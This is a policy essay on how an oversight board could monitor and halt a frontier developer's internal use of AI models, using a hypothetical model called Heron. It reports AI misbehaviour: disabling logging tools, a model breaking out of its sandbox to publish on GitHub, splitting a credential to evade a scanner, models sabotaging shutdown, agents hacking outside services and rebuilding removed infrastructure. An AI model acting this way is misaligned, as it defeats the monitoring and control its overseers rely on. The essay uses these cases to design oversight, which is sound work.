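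External experts have no duty to the shareholders and no strategy to defend, but the company still pays them. People who understand frontier models well enough to judge them also often own shares in a competitor, get research funding from a developer, or hope to work for one. An expert who approves a dangerous model may lose some reputation, while a director who ignores obvious warnings could face legal action. Legal responsibility can make directors more careful than experts, but it can also make them care more about having records that justify their decisions than about whether the model is safe.

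A committee of directors who owe their seats to the chief executive is a poor safeguard against his using Heron to gain power, and outsiders he did not choose would be better.

A company could combine expert review with oversight by a committee of directors. Experts would rule on each internal use within days, and a board resolution would make their refusals binding on management. The director committee could overturn a refusal only by a recorded vote with written reasons, so the people with legal authority would have to take responsibility for rejecting the experts' technical judgement. If the company also put this procedure in its published framework, executives who bypassed the experts would expose the company to a penalty under California law. The company could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its justification for the change within 30 days.

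## What an oversight board needs to see

If a board's only source of information is management, it cannot refuse a model that management hasn't disclosed, even if its refusals are binding. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, has said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from Twitter.

Information rights entitle a body to receive or demand records, test results and access to staff. A right to demand Heron's logs helps a board that already suspects a problem, while a monthly list of every model in internal use, sent without a request, can give the board reason to suspect one. Delaware law lets a company's directors inspect its records for purposes reasonably related to their position, so a committee of directors starts with a broad right to demand information. An external board has only the rights its founding documents grant.

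A summary can mislead even if nothing in it is false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version put the effect of AI on the company's research at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A board that gets only management's summary is in the same position as readers of the public version.

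### The records in Apollo Research's design

Stix and colleagues propose that the overseeing board receive reviews of how staff use a model, audits of access permissions, updates from the internal deployment team, logs, and outside assessments, and that it have a channel for staff reports. Each of these can reveal something the others miss.

A usage review compares how people use Heron with what the policy allows. It might show that engineers who began by asking for bug fixes now let Heron design whole experiments, without breaking any rules. It will miss any use that staff don't record, or that they record under a harmless heading.

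An audit of access permissions could find that 65 people can access Heron when the board approved 40, or that a forgotten service account lets another AI system call it. But the audit would not show how people used their access, or whether Heron has obtained a password that nobody meant to give it.

The internal deployment team's updates are the easiest records for a board to understand, because they explain what the results mean. But they share the weakness of the team's original report, since the same employees write both.

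Logs are the most detailed record and the hardest to use. They can show that Heron tried to open a forbidden directory, but only if the logging worked and someone reads the logs. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their observation tools as security-critical infrastructure. The same month it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A clean log is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour, especially for a model that has already disabled a logging tool in tests. The board should ask about gaps in the logs as well as entries, and the company should keep a copy of the logs where Heron cannot alter it.

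Most of what an oversight board needs to see comes from people who answer to the company's managers. The board can get information without going through those managers by using internal auditors, outside assessors working inside the company, and employees who report to it directly.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors test whether a company's controls work, and report to the board of directors rather than to the managers they check. Banks and listed companies have had them for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses what the auditors should examine, who should employ them, how often they should audit and what they should see.

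The paper divides the possible scope of an audit into three levels. Model-level audits examine the model, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous capabilities measure what they should. They give the most direct evidence, but they need scarce specialists and their findings go out of date quickly. They may not be feasible for a model that changes every few days before release. System-level audits check the access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response around the model. Ordinary security auditors can do much of this work, and the results stay current longer, but they don't show how dangerous the model is. Governance-level audits examine who made a decision, what they knew and whether anyone could override them. These are the cheapest, but a company can have good paperwork and still act badly in practice. The credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures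 in 2017, yet attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that it had left unpatched.

System-level audits seem like the best place for the board to start, because the internal deployment team already tests the model and somebody else should test the restrictions. An auditor could also make a very valuable governance check by comparing the models running on the company's computers with the board's list of approved models. This would expose a manager who had kept Heron "in testing" to avoid a vote, which none of the board's other papers would do reliably.

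Auditors employed by the company know its systems and can read sensitive material without taking it outside, but outsiders may regard their work as "marking one's own homework". An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but the company has to share the most secrets under this arrangement, and the firm may hope to sell it consulting work. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed model, in which an internal chief auditor plans the work and brings in specialists. The chief auditor can keep the most sensitive files and let the specialists work from verified answers. METR did something similar when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, relying mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions. This approach protects secrets, but reviewers have to trust the answers they are given.

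An audit's value depends on what the auditors can access. Organisation charts and written procedures show only what is supposed to happen. To learn what actually happens, auditors need interviews and incident records, plus logs and test results for technical controls. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Auditing standards therefore distinguish "reasonable assurance", which requires enough evidence to conclude that a control works, from "limited assurance", which means only that the auditor found nothing wrong in the material they saw. A board should always ask which level of assurance an audit provides.

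The main problem is that audits are slow. High-risk areas are usually audited once a year, while the paper puts the average gap between major model releases at about 110 days. Even a "rapid" review takes six to eight weeks, so an audit can't inform an urgent first decision on Heron unless the auditors have already examined the monitoring system. After that decision, automated checks could alert the board within hours if a forty-first engineer got access, but someone would have to audit those checks too.

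The paper bases its argument on professional standards and examples from other industries, and doesn't test an audit function at a frontier developer. The internal teams promised under the White House Accord may provide the first evidence, if they can report to directors without going through the executives they check.

### Embedded assessors

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses many risks of internal use, because those risks depend partly on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how it responds to worrying behaviour. The paper gives the example of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack originated long before there was a final version to test.

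Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions. For the assessment of research speed that METR published in November, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

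Redactions had been a much smaller problem in METR's spring assessment of four developers' internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no further redactions were important to its conclusions. Much of the difference is probably due to the subject matter, because evidence about how AI speeds up research is valuable to competitors. Outsiders are therefore likely to see the least evidence about the kind of internal use that most worries Stix and colleagues.

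OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Their terms vary considerably:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside the company for four months. One of the claims they will check is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.
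- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far, and plans a further test of the company's monitors.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to at least one internal-only model and to models' raw reasoning.

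Transluce's terms matter most for an oversight board because they are the clearest example so far of an embedded assessor reporting to one. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models, which are the models outsiders know least about. But its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, the OpenAI Foundation committee that oversees safety decisions at OpenAI. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to that committee. Anthropic, by contrast, presents METR's role as a form of public accountability, with METR publishing its results.

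The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The limits could significantly affect the results. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale researchers warn that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding.

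*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a more basic criticism, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. The social ties are a fair concern, but they haven't stopped METR from disagreeing publicly with Anthropic about its July models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the November assessment but received free use of Anthropic's models, and its team amounted to only about two and a half full-time people.

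Revocable access is a harder problem, but an oversight board could help. If the board appointed the assessor, approved the scope and had to consent before the company ended the contract, executives couldn't quietly get rid of an assessor who had found something. The board should also hear about problems immediately. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay makes sense for a vulnerability that strangers could exploit, but it doesn't justify withholding the finding from a board that could restrict the model in the meantime.

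### Reports from staff

An engineer may know that her team has been relying on Heron for weeks while calling it a test. The documents may not show this, and an assessor who can speak only to approved employees might never meet her.

California's SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel and entitles anyone who uses it to monthly updates on the investigation. But the law's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which could exclude an engineer who uses Heron to write training code. Directors may also wait three months for a report, which is too long if the model is already training its successor. An oversight board needs an address that any employee or contractor can write to, and a member or staff investigator who reads the reports within a day or two.

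Anonymity will often fail. If only forty people use Heron, for example, the details of a complaint may identify its author. A ban on retaliation is therefore more important, and the board should be able to ask why somebody who reported a problem has lost access, been moved or been dismissed. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts OpenAI's outside assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule is a poor model for this channel, because few people would use such a route to complain about a senior manager.

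Staff reports can also be incomplete or wrong. Employees who own shares may stay quiet to protect the company's valuation, and people who work with a model every day can get used to behaviour that would alarm a newcomer. Others may file a report because they misunderstood something or hold a grudge. A board should treat a report as a lead for the auditors or the embedded assessor to follow up, because it would soon lose credibility if it halted Heron on one unchecked complaint. Still, more than two dozen people were willing to talk anonymously to Axios in November about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some may have tried internal channels too, but a board should hear such concerns before a journalist does.

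### Secrecy, security and overload

Developers have already objected to sharing some information because they want to keep it secret. Anthropic defended the redactions in METR's November report by saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to share the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The company has a reasonable case against publication, since publishing a way to double the speed of AI research could make the race between developers worse. But a board could see the information without it being published. Board members can sign confidentiality agreements, and METR's staff did not need to publish the evidence to judge it.

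The objection is stronger against an outside expert with ties to a competitor. The company could reasonably withhold files on training methods from such a member, as long as it doesn't decide alone who has a conflict. METR's own six levels of confidentiality are a workable precedent. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by codename (METR, 2026).

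Even if nobody leaks, confidential review deprives a board of criticism from other scientists. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too young to support safety standards based on opaque judgement. Companies rarely make claims that an auditor could cleanly verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A board could therefore see all the evidence and still misread it. It could reduce this risk by publishing its reasoning with the commercial details removed, but only partly, because the argument may depend on those details.

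The security objection is that every additional reader is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses. A few part-time board members with ordinary laptops would be easier to attack than METR.

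They would seldom need the most dangerous material, however. The board has to know that the monitor missed 3% of attacks, and perhaps to question the people who designed those attacks, but it doesn't need a copy of the attacks or of Heron's weights. Where members do need technical evidence, Gomez and colleagues suggest isolated reading environments, tiers of access and time-limited sessions. OpenAI has already given Apollo temporary, rate-limited access to the private reasoning of two earlier models. But a company that monitors a reading room can see which files the board reads, and might work out who had complained. Staff reports should therefore stay on a system that the company doesn't run.

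Oversight can overload both the developer and the board. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditing too often leads to "assurance fatigue" and takes engineers and safety staff away from their work. A board that receives 900 pages could miss the one bad result on page 640. Anthropic's automated monitoring flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and no board could read more than a tiny fraction of them.

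A small permanent staff and a good rule for choosing which transcripts to read would help the board. If the staff draw 300 transcripts at random and find no serious violation, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all transcripts contain one, assuming they would recognise a violation. A sample of this size would catch a common problem that managers had left out of their summary, but it would almost certainly miss a rare one, so the board also needs to see the most serious flagged cases. The company should not choose either set on its own.

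### A minimum package for one decision

The package below combines these proposals and arrangements and applies them to the request to let Heron write training code. None of the sources proposes it in this form.

| What the board receives | What it would contain for Heron | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The exact version, the users, the tasks, the permissions and the reason for urgency | The internal deployment team |
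| A register of models in internal use | Every model doing real work, including those still labelled as tests | Internal audit, against computing records |
| The full test report | All results, including the 4 runs in 1,000, with a list of tests that the team planned and skipped | An embedded assessor, who repeats some tests and adds others |
| Evidence on the restrictions | The monitor's 3% failure rate, the expected number of tasks a week, current access permissions and the latest outside attack exercise | Internal audit, with outside specialists |
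| Incidents and logs | Serious flagged cases, a random sample of transcripts and any gaps in logging | The board's own staff |
| Disagreement | Objections from the testing team and relevant staff reports | Nobody edits these before the board reads them |
| An outside opinion | An unredacted assessment, with a list of requests for access that the company refused | The board, by questioning the assessor |

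The company can prepare much of this before anyone asks to use Heron. The register, the permissions and the audit of the monitoring system should already exist, so an urgent request would mainly require the new test results and an outside assessor's opinion on them. If the assessor needs another week, the board could let five engineers use Heron under close supervision until the opinion arrives. If the company refuses to hand over the list of skipped tests, the board has good reason to keep Heron in the test environment.

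## The power to halt or restrict internal use

A board that has read the file on Heron may hold any of four powers over the model. An approval right means the board must agree before anyone uses Heron. A halt power lets the board order staff to stop using Heron, but they don't need its approval to start. A power to impose conditions lets the board decide how staff use the model, though not whether they use it. A power to advise lets the board recommend any of these measures, but management makes the decision.

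### Silence and divided votes

The four powers differ most when the board fails to act. A seven-member board could deadlock, for example, if one member is ill and the other six split evenly over whether Heron's monitor is good enough.

| Power | If the board never meets | If the board splits three to three |
|---|---|---|
| Approval right | Heron stays off | Heron stays off |
| Halt power | Heron keeps running | Heron keeps running |
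| Power to impose conditions | Heron runs on whatever terms already apply | No new condition takes effect |
| Power to advise | Management decides | Management decides, and can cite the half that agrees with it |

Stix and colleagues give their oversight board a right of approval, so the people who want to use the model must first win a vote. A board with a halt power has to notice a problem, meet and agree to act while Heron is already in use.

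Supermajority rules also have opposite effects on the power to approve a deployment and the power to halt one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a hypothetical US government project to build human-level AI, including a board that would need a supermajority to allow internal deployment or to resume training after a pause. If a supermajority is five votes out of seven, three members can block Heron's deployment, but if a halt order also needs five votes, three members can keep Heron running. It makes more sense to require a supermajority to start or restart a model and at most a simple majority to stop it.

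The board needs more than a right to approve Heron, because Heron will change after the vote. It also needs the power to halt Heron between votes, and its approvals should expire. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes something similar for individual AI agents. Each would have a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date, after which it stops unless somebody renews it. If the board's approval of Heron lapsed after 90 days, Heron would again be off unless the board met to renew it.

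A board that can only set conditions has no adequate response when no condition is strict enough. It could require a person to check every line Heron writes, but that is close to a ban, and management could fairly object that the board had exceeded its powers. Advice is weaker still, even when management must respond to it. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose recommendations the Department of Energy must answer but may reject. A written rejection wouldn't prevent an accident with Heron, though it would be useful evidence afterward.

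Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent team inside each developer with authority to halt a short, published list of actions. Their examples are starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). A published list makes it harder for executives to dispute the team's authority in a crisis. It also leaves gaps, since only the last item concerns internal use, and a company could argue that Heron stays in its sandbox when it launches training runs on the company's own machines.

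### The range of orders

Most of the time the board will want something milder than a shutdown. It could narrow access, for example by cutting Heron's users from 40 engineers to 10. It could also ban or cap particular tasks. Stix and colleagues suggest limiting the percentage of critical code that an internal model may write autonomously. A pause stops all use while the company investigates. Withdrawal permanently ends internal use of that version, although the company may keep a copy in isolation to study what went wrong.

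Orders to restrict a model's use need more preparation than orders to halt it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. That order came from a government and also covered released models, but a board could face the same problem. If the company can't separate Heron's work on training code from its other work, an order banning only the training-code work will stop all of it, and board members who know this may hesitate to issue the order.

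An order should also specify what would end it. Perez finds that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit the conditions for restarting it. In the Anthropic case, access returned in stages after the company had trained a filter that blocked the safeguard bypass the government had objected to. For Heron, the board might order a pause until the monitor misses fewer than 1% of attacks in a test designed by an outside assessor. Without such a condition, the board will have no good way to tell the research division whether the pause is over.

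### Authority and the means to use it

Perez examined what was missing when nobody stopped a harmful AI system. Two language models from rival developers independently classified about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, and Perez settled their disagreements under rules set in advance. In 972 of the 1,213 retained cases, nothing interrupted the system. In 632 of those, the system could have been stopped if the missing legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) had been in place.

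For systems that act autonomously, the pattern reversed, and technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the finding may not apply to models such as Heron. The two language models also agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. The study is good evidence that either element can be missing, but much weaker evidence about which one a frontier developer is likely to lack.

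Legal authority to halt or restrict internal use is scarce. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. None of the frontier developers' safety frameworks he examined provides for halting a model that is already running. A board would have to get that power from its own founding documents.

A model only produces output, and a separate program turns the output into actions. The company controls that program, so it does not need Heron's cooperation to stop it. It can revoke the program's passwords, close its accounts or cut its connections, whatever the model produces. Asking the model to stop is much less reliable. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, and in which most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown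 was in their standing instructions. The situations were artificial, though, and in more realistic tests resistance to shutdown was among the less common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%.

It is difficult to make a halt order cover everything that needs to stop. Heron may be running in hundreds of copies, and it may have launched training jobs that continue after every copy has stopped. An order that covers only the model would leave those jobs running. OpenAI had a related problem with the agents that compromised its infrastructure. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped the message board they had set up there, but the agents built another message board within days of the tests restarting.

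Stopping a system can also cause damage. An abrupt shutdown of a chemical plant can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, so they shut equipment down in a set order. Halting Heron halfway through a change to a shared database could leave the database unusable, so the engineers should work out a safe shutdown order in advance. They should also ensure the stop mechanism checks who is giving the command. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

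OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, introduced in November 2026, for stopping models across the company's research infrastructure. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that this followed an alert that failed to produce the expected stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact", and they want an independent observer at the test. To catch failures like the one Olivier reports, the board could rehearse by ordering an unannounced halt of Heron every few months and having its own staff check for copies and jobs still running.

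### How OpenAI paused a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes in unusual detail how the company took a model away from its own staff. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. A limited group of employees was using it under monitoring when it began to misbehave in ways that the company's tests had not caught.

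In one case, OpenAI was evaluating the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Pausing the model afterward could not have undone that, which would have mattered much more if the model had published something dangerous.

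In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a scanner blocked it for using an access credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program ran. It wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that checked one action at a time could miss the plan.

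OpenAI then paused internal use of the model. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

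A board might have questioned that judgement. In one of the "low-severity" cases, the model, without a good reason, explored other machines assigned to its user and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, and only a timeout stopped it from running. Perhaps neither could have done much harm in that setting, but the people grading the incidents worked for the company that wanted to resume using the model. OpenAI does not disclose who ordered the pause, who approved the return or how long the model was off.

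The pause also covered only one model's use by staff. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. Yet on the day it published this account, the company was shutting down the service for its training environments because of the separate compromise by agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which models used tools.

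### When stopping is worth the cost

A simple rule can help a board decide whether to halt a model, but the board should not rely on it alone. Let *p* be the chance that the model causes serious harm on a given day, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the loss from stopping the model for that day. Under this rule, the board should stop the model when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

In an invented example, a day without Heron costs the company $20 million in idle staff, unused computing and delayed products, and a serious accident would cost $10 billion. The threshold is then $20 million divided by $10 billion, or 0.2% a day. This is less cautious than it may sound, because a daily risk of 0.2% adds up to about a 52% chance of an accident over a year.

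Suppose that the company would bear only 5% of the loss, or $500 million, and other people would bear the rest. An executive who counts only the company's share would wait until the risk reached 4% a day, twenty times the threshold for society as a whole. At that level, the chance of an accident passes 50% in 17 days. Outsiders already bear some of the harm. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and four unnamed services, none of which were part of the test that went wrong. The gap between the two thresholds is the best economic argument for a board that doesn't answer to management, provided the board counts the whole loss.

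A board can also use the rule to compare a halt with a milder order. Suppose Heron's risk is 0.3% a day, so that its expected loss is $30 million. Stopping it would cost $20 million, which is less than the expected loss. But if narrower access and closer monitoring would cut the risk to 0.05% and cost $4 million a day, the remaining expected loss would be $5 million. The total would then be $9 million, making the restriction better than the halt. Monitoring can require substantial computing. OpenAI estimates that its new system uses roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors.

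The rule's great weakness is that nobody knows *p*. Heron disabled its logging tool in 4 of 1,000 test runs, but the daily chance of a disaster also depends on what Heron can reach, whether the monitor works and whether Heron behaves differently outside a test. Nuclear regulators can ask for designs in which a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years, because engineers can model how the parts of a reactor fail. But Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that there is no established method for forecasting AI catastrophes and that experts disagree enormously. Insiders can also be badly wrong. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July, so any estimate they had made in May would probably have been much too low.

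The rule can still be useful when experts disagree. Suppose one group puts Heron's risk at 0.01% a day and another at 1%. The weighted average crosses the 0.2% threshold once the board gives the pessimists about a 19% chance of being right. Members who can't estimate *p* may still be able to judge whether the pessimists are that likely to be right.

The loss is also hard to value in dollars. If the worst case were a $10 trillion catastrophe, the threshold would fall to one in 500,000 a day, far below what tests could measure. Human extinction has no sensible dollar value. For such harms, the board would do better to set firm limits in advance and require the company to show that Heron stays within them.

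The rule also assumes that halting for a day permanently removes a day's risk. If Heron comes back unchanged, the company has mostly postponed the danger. A pause helps far more when people use it to find and fix the fault, as OpenAI did with its long-running model.

### Stopping first and asking the board afterwards

OpenAI's model took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox. Seven part-time board members could hardly read the alert, find a time to talk and vote in an hour, so the board has to delegate part of its halt power to an officer on duty. The safest arrangement lets the officer stop Heron immediately, on suspicion, but lets only the board lift the order, because a mistaken restart could do permanent harm while a mistaken stop delays work by some hours. This also protects the officer from executives who might otherwise pressure her to reverse the order.

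OpenAI introduced a version of this in August. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good default because doubt leads to a pause. But an agent could keep acting for an hour across the two periods, and three teams share the decision, one of which has an interest in continuing the work. The monitor on the long-running model acts faster, but the user can resume the session after looking at the alert. Letting the user decide is sensible for routine false alarms, but it is much too weak a safeguard against a model that is trying to break out.

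Hastings-Woodhouse would give the power to more people. Any member of the technical staff could immediately halt a training run through a single contact person, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have to justify the halt to compliance and risk staff within an hour, and a credible threat would be reported to the board within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. This limits sabotage by a disgruntled employee, but it also means that a halt could lapse because a senior person did nothing. Heron would do better to keep the halt in force and require the board to meet within, say, 24 hours.

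Giving everyone the power to stop something doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. In February 2026, a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Perez describes how riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he later died. A developer should let any employee raise the alarm, but make one named officer on each shift responsible for acting on it.

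The officer will sometimes order a stop that proves unnecessary. At $20 million a day, an unnecessary six-hour stop costs $5 million, and one a month would cost $60 million a year. On the same invented figures, that is worth paying if the power to stop work cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by more than 0.6 percentage points. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend judging such decisions by what the person knew at the time rather than by the outcome. They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score. An officer who never stops anything may be timid, or may be working with a very well-run research division.

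### Safety research and competitors

One drawback of halts is that they can interrupt safety research, which developers increasingly do with their best models. Anthropic, for example, has used agents to work on supervising stronger models. But a halt can be selective. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its paused research item by item and moved safety and alignment work to its more secure environments first. Still, it admitted that meeting the new security standards had caused great cost and delay. In August, much of the work involving its Astra model was still on hold.

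An exemption for safety research could become the biggest loophole in the order, because a research division can describe much of its work as safety research. The board should distinguish research that studies Heron from research that Heron carries out. Staff need to keep testing a suspect model in isolation to find out what is wrong with it. But a halt should first stop the model from designing safety measures for its successor, which is the use Stix and colleagues fear most.

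The other objection is that competitors will carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that pauses alone may fall years behind its rivals without making anyone safer. This is a serious problem for a long halt, and no single company's board can solve it. If a less careful developer takes the lead, the halt could even increase the total risk. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

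The argument is much weaker for the orders a board would usually give. A company won't lose its position by banning Heron from one task for a month or switching it off for two days. Even a two-week training pause didn't stop OpenAI from competing. Stopping a model that is about to break into someone else's systems makes the world safer whatever the company's rivals are doing, because the danger comes from that model.

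Competition belongs in the calculation, as part of *C*. Management can present evidence that a month's halt would lose the company particular customers or staff, and the board can weigh it against the risk. A rival's progress should not let management cancel the order by itself, since in a close race some rival is nearly always making progress. The company should decide before any crisis whether a halt stands when competitors continue, and put the answer in the document that gives the board its powers.

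## Who sits on the board, who appoints them and who can remove them

The document that gives a board its powers should also specify who holds them, because the power to halt Heron is worth little if the members would never dare use it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of such a body into five questions: what it is responsible for, whether it belongs to the company or is a separate legal entity, who its members are, how it makes decisions and whether these bind the company, and what money, information and outside help it gets. The paper defines an ethics board as any group intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and much of the work it discusses is advisory. The choice of members matters even more for a board that can switch off a model. Schuett and colleagues conclude that most of a board's value depends on whether its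 members are able and willing to pursue its mission.

### Four memberships

| Members | What they know | What they stand to lose | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | The models, the code and the shortcuts their colleagues take | Jobs, promotions and shares | The managers whose requests they judge |
| Outside experts | The technology, but little about the company beyond what it shows them | Reputation, and perhaps future work in the industry | Whoever appoints and reappoints them |
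| Independent directors | The company's strategy and finances, seldom the technology | Their seats, the value of any shares and, rarely, a lawsuit | Whoever elects them, usually the shareholders |
| A mixed body | All of the above, if the members share it | Different things, so no single threat works on everyone | Several people or groups at once |

Schuett and colleagues point out that employees find things out most easily because they have contacts across the company and understand how it really works. But their careers, like those of the internal deployment team, depend on the executives who want the model. Senior managers can usually disband a board of employees whenever they like, and its members have little protection if they oppose a project. Employees are therefore much more useful as witnesses and advisers than as a voting majority.

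Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts because they have fewer conflicts of interest and so may be more willing to open further inquiries. They suggest that a company could recruit from an external board it already has, or that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by developers, could do the job provisionally. The Forum looks like a weak choice because companies that expect to be reviewed by one another soon have a reason to be lenient, and a company judged harshly could plausibly complain of sabotage by a rival.

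A separate board of experts normally gets its authority from a contract with the company. Schuett and colleagues warn that such a board still can't force the company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach of contract. That liability may be very small, because courts normally award compensation for the other side's loss, and the board loses nothing when Heron keeps running. The contract could set the damages in advance, but American courts often refuse to enforce sums that look like punishment.

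Independent directors don't have that problem, since they can dismiss the chief executive. Until recently, few companies had given them a clear role in safety decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the written policies of 12 AI companies and found that only three had oversight by a board risk committee or something close to it. Nine scored 10% or less on this measure, and in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether a model went ahead. The South Korean internet company Naver was an exception, with a policy that gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee. The White House Accord should raise these scores, though the committees may still defer to the chief executive in practice.

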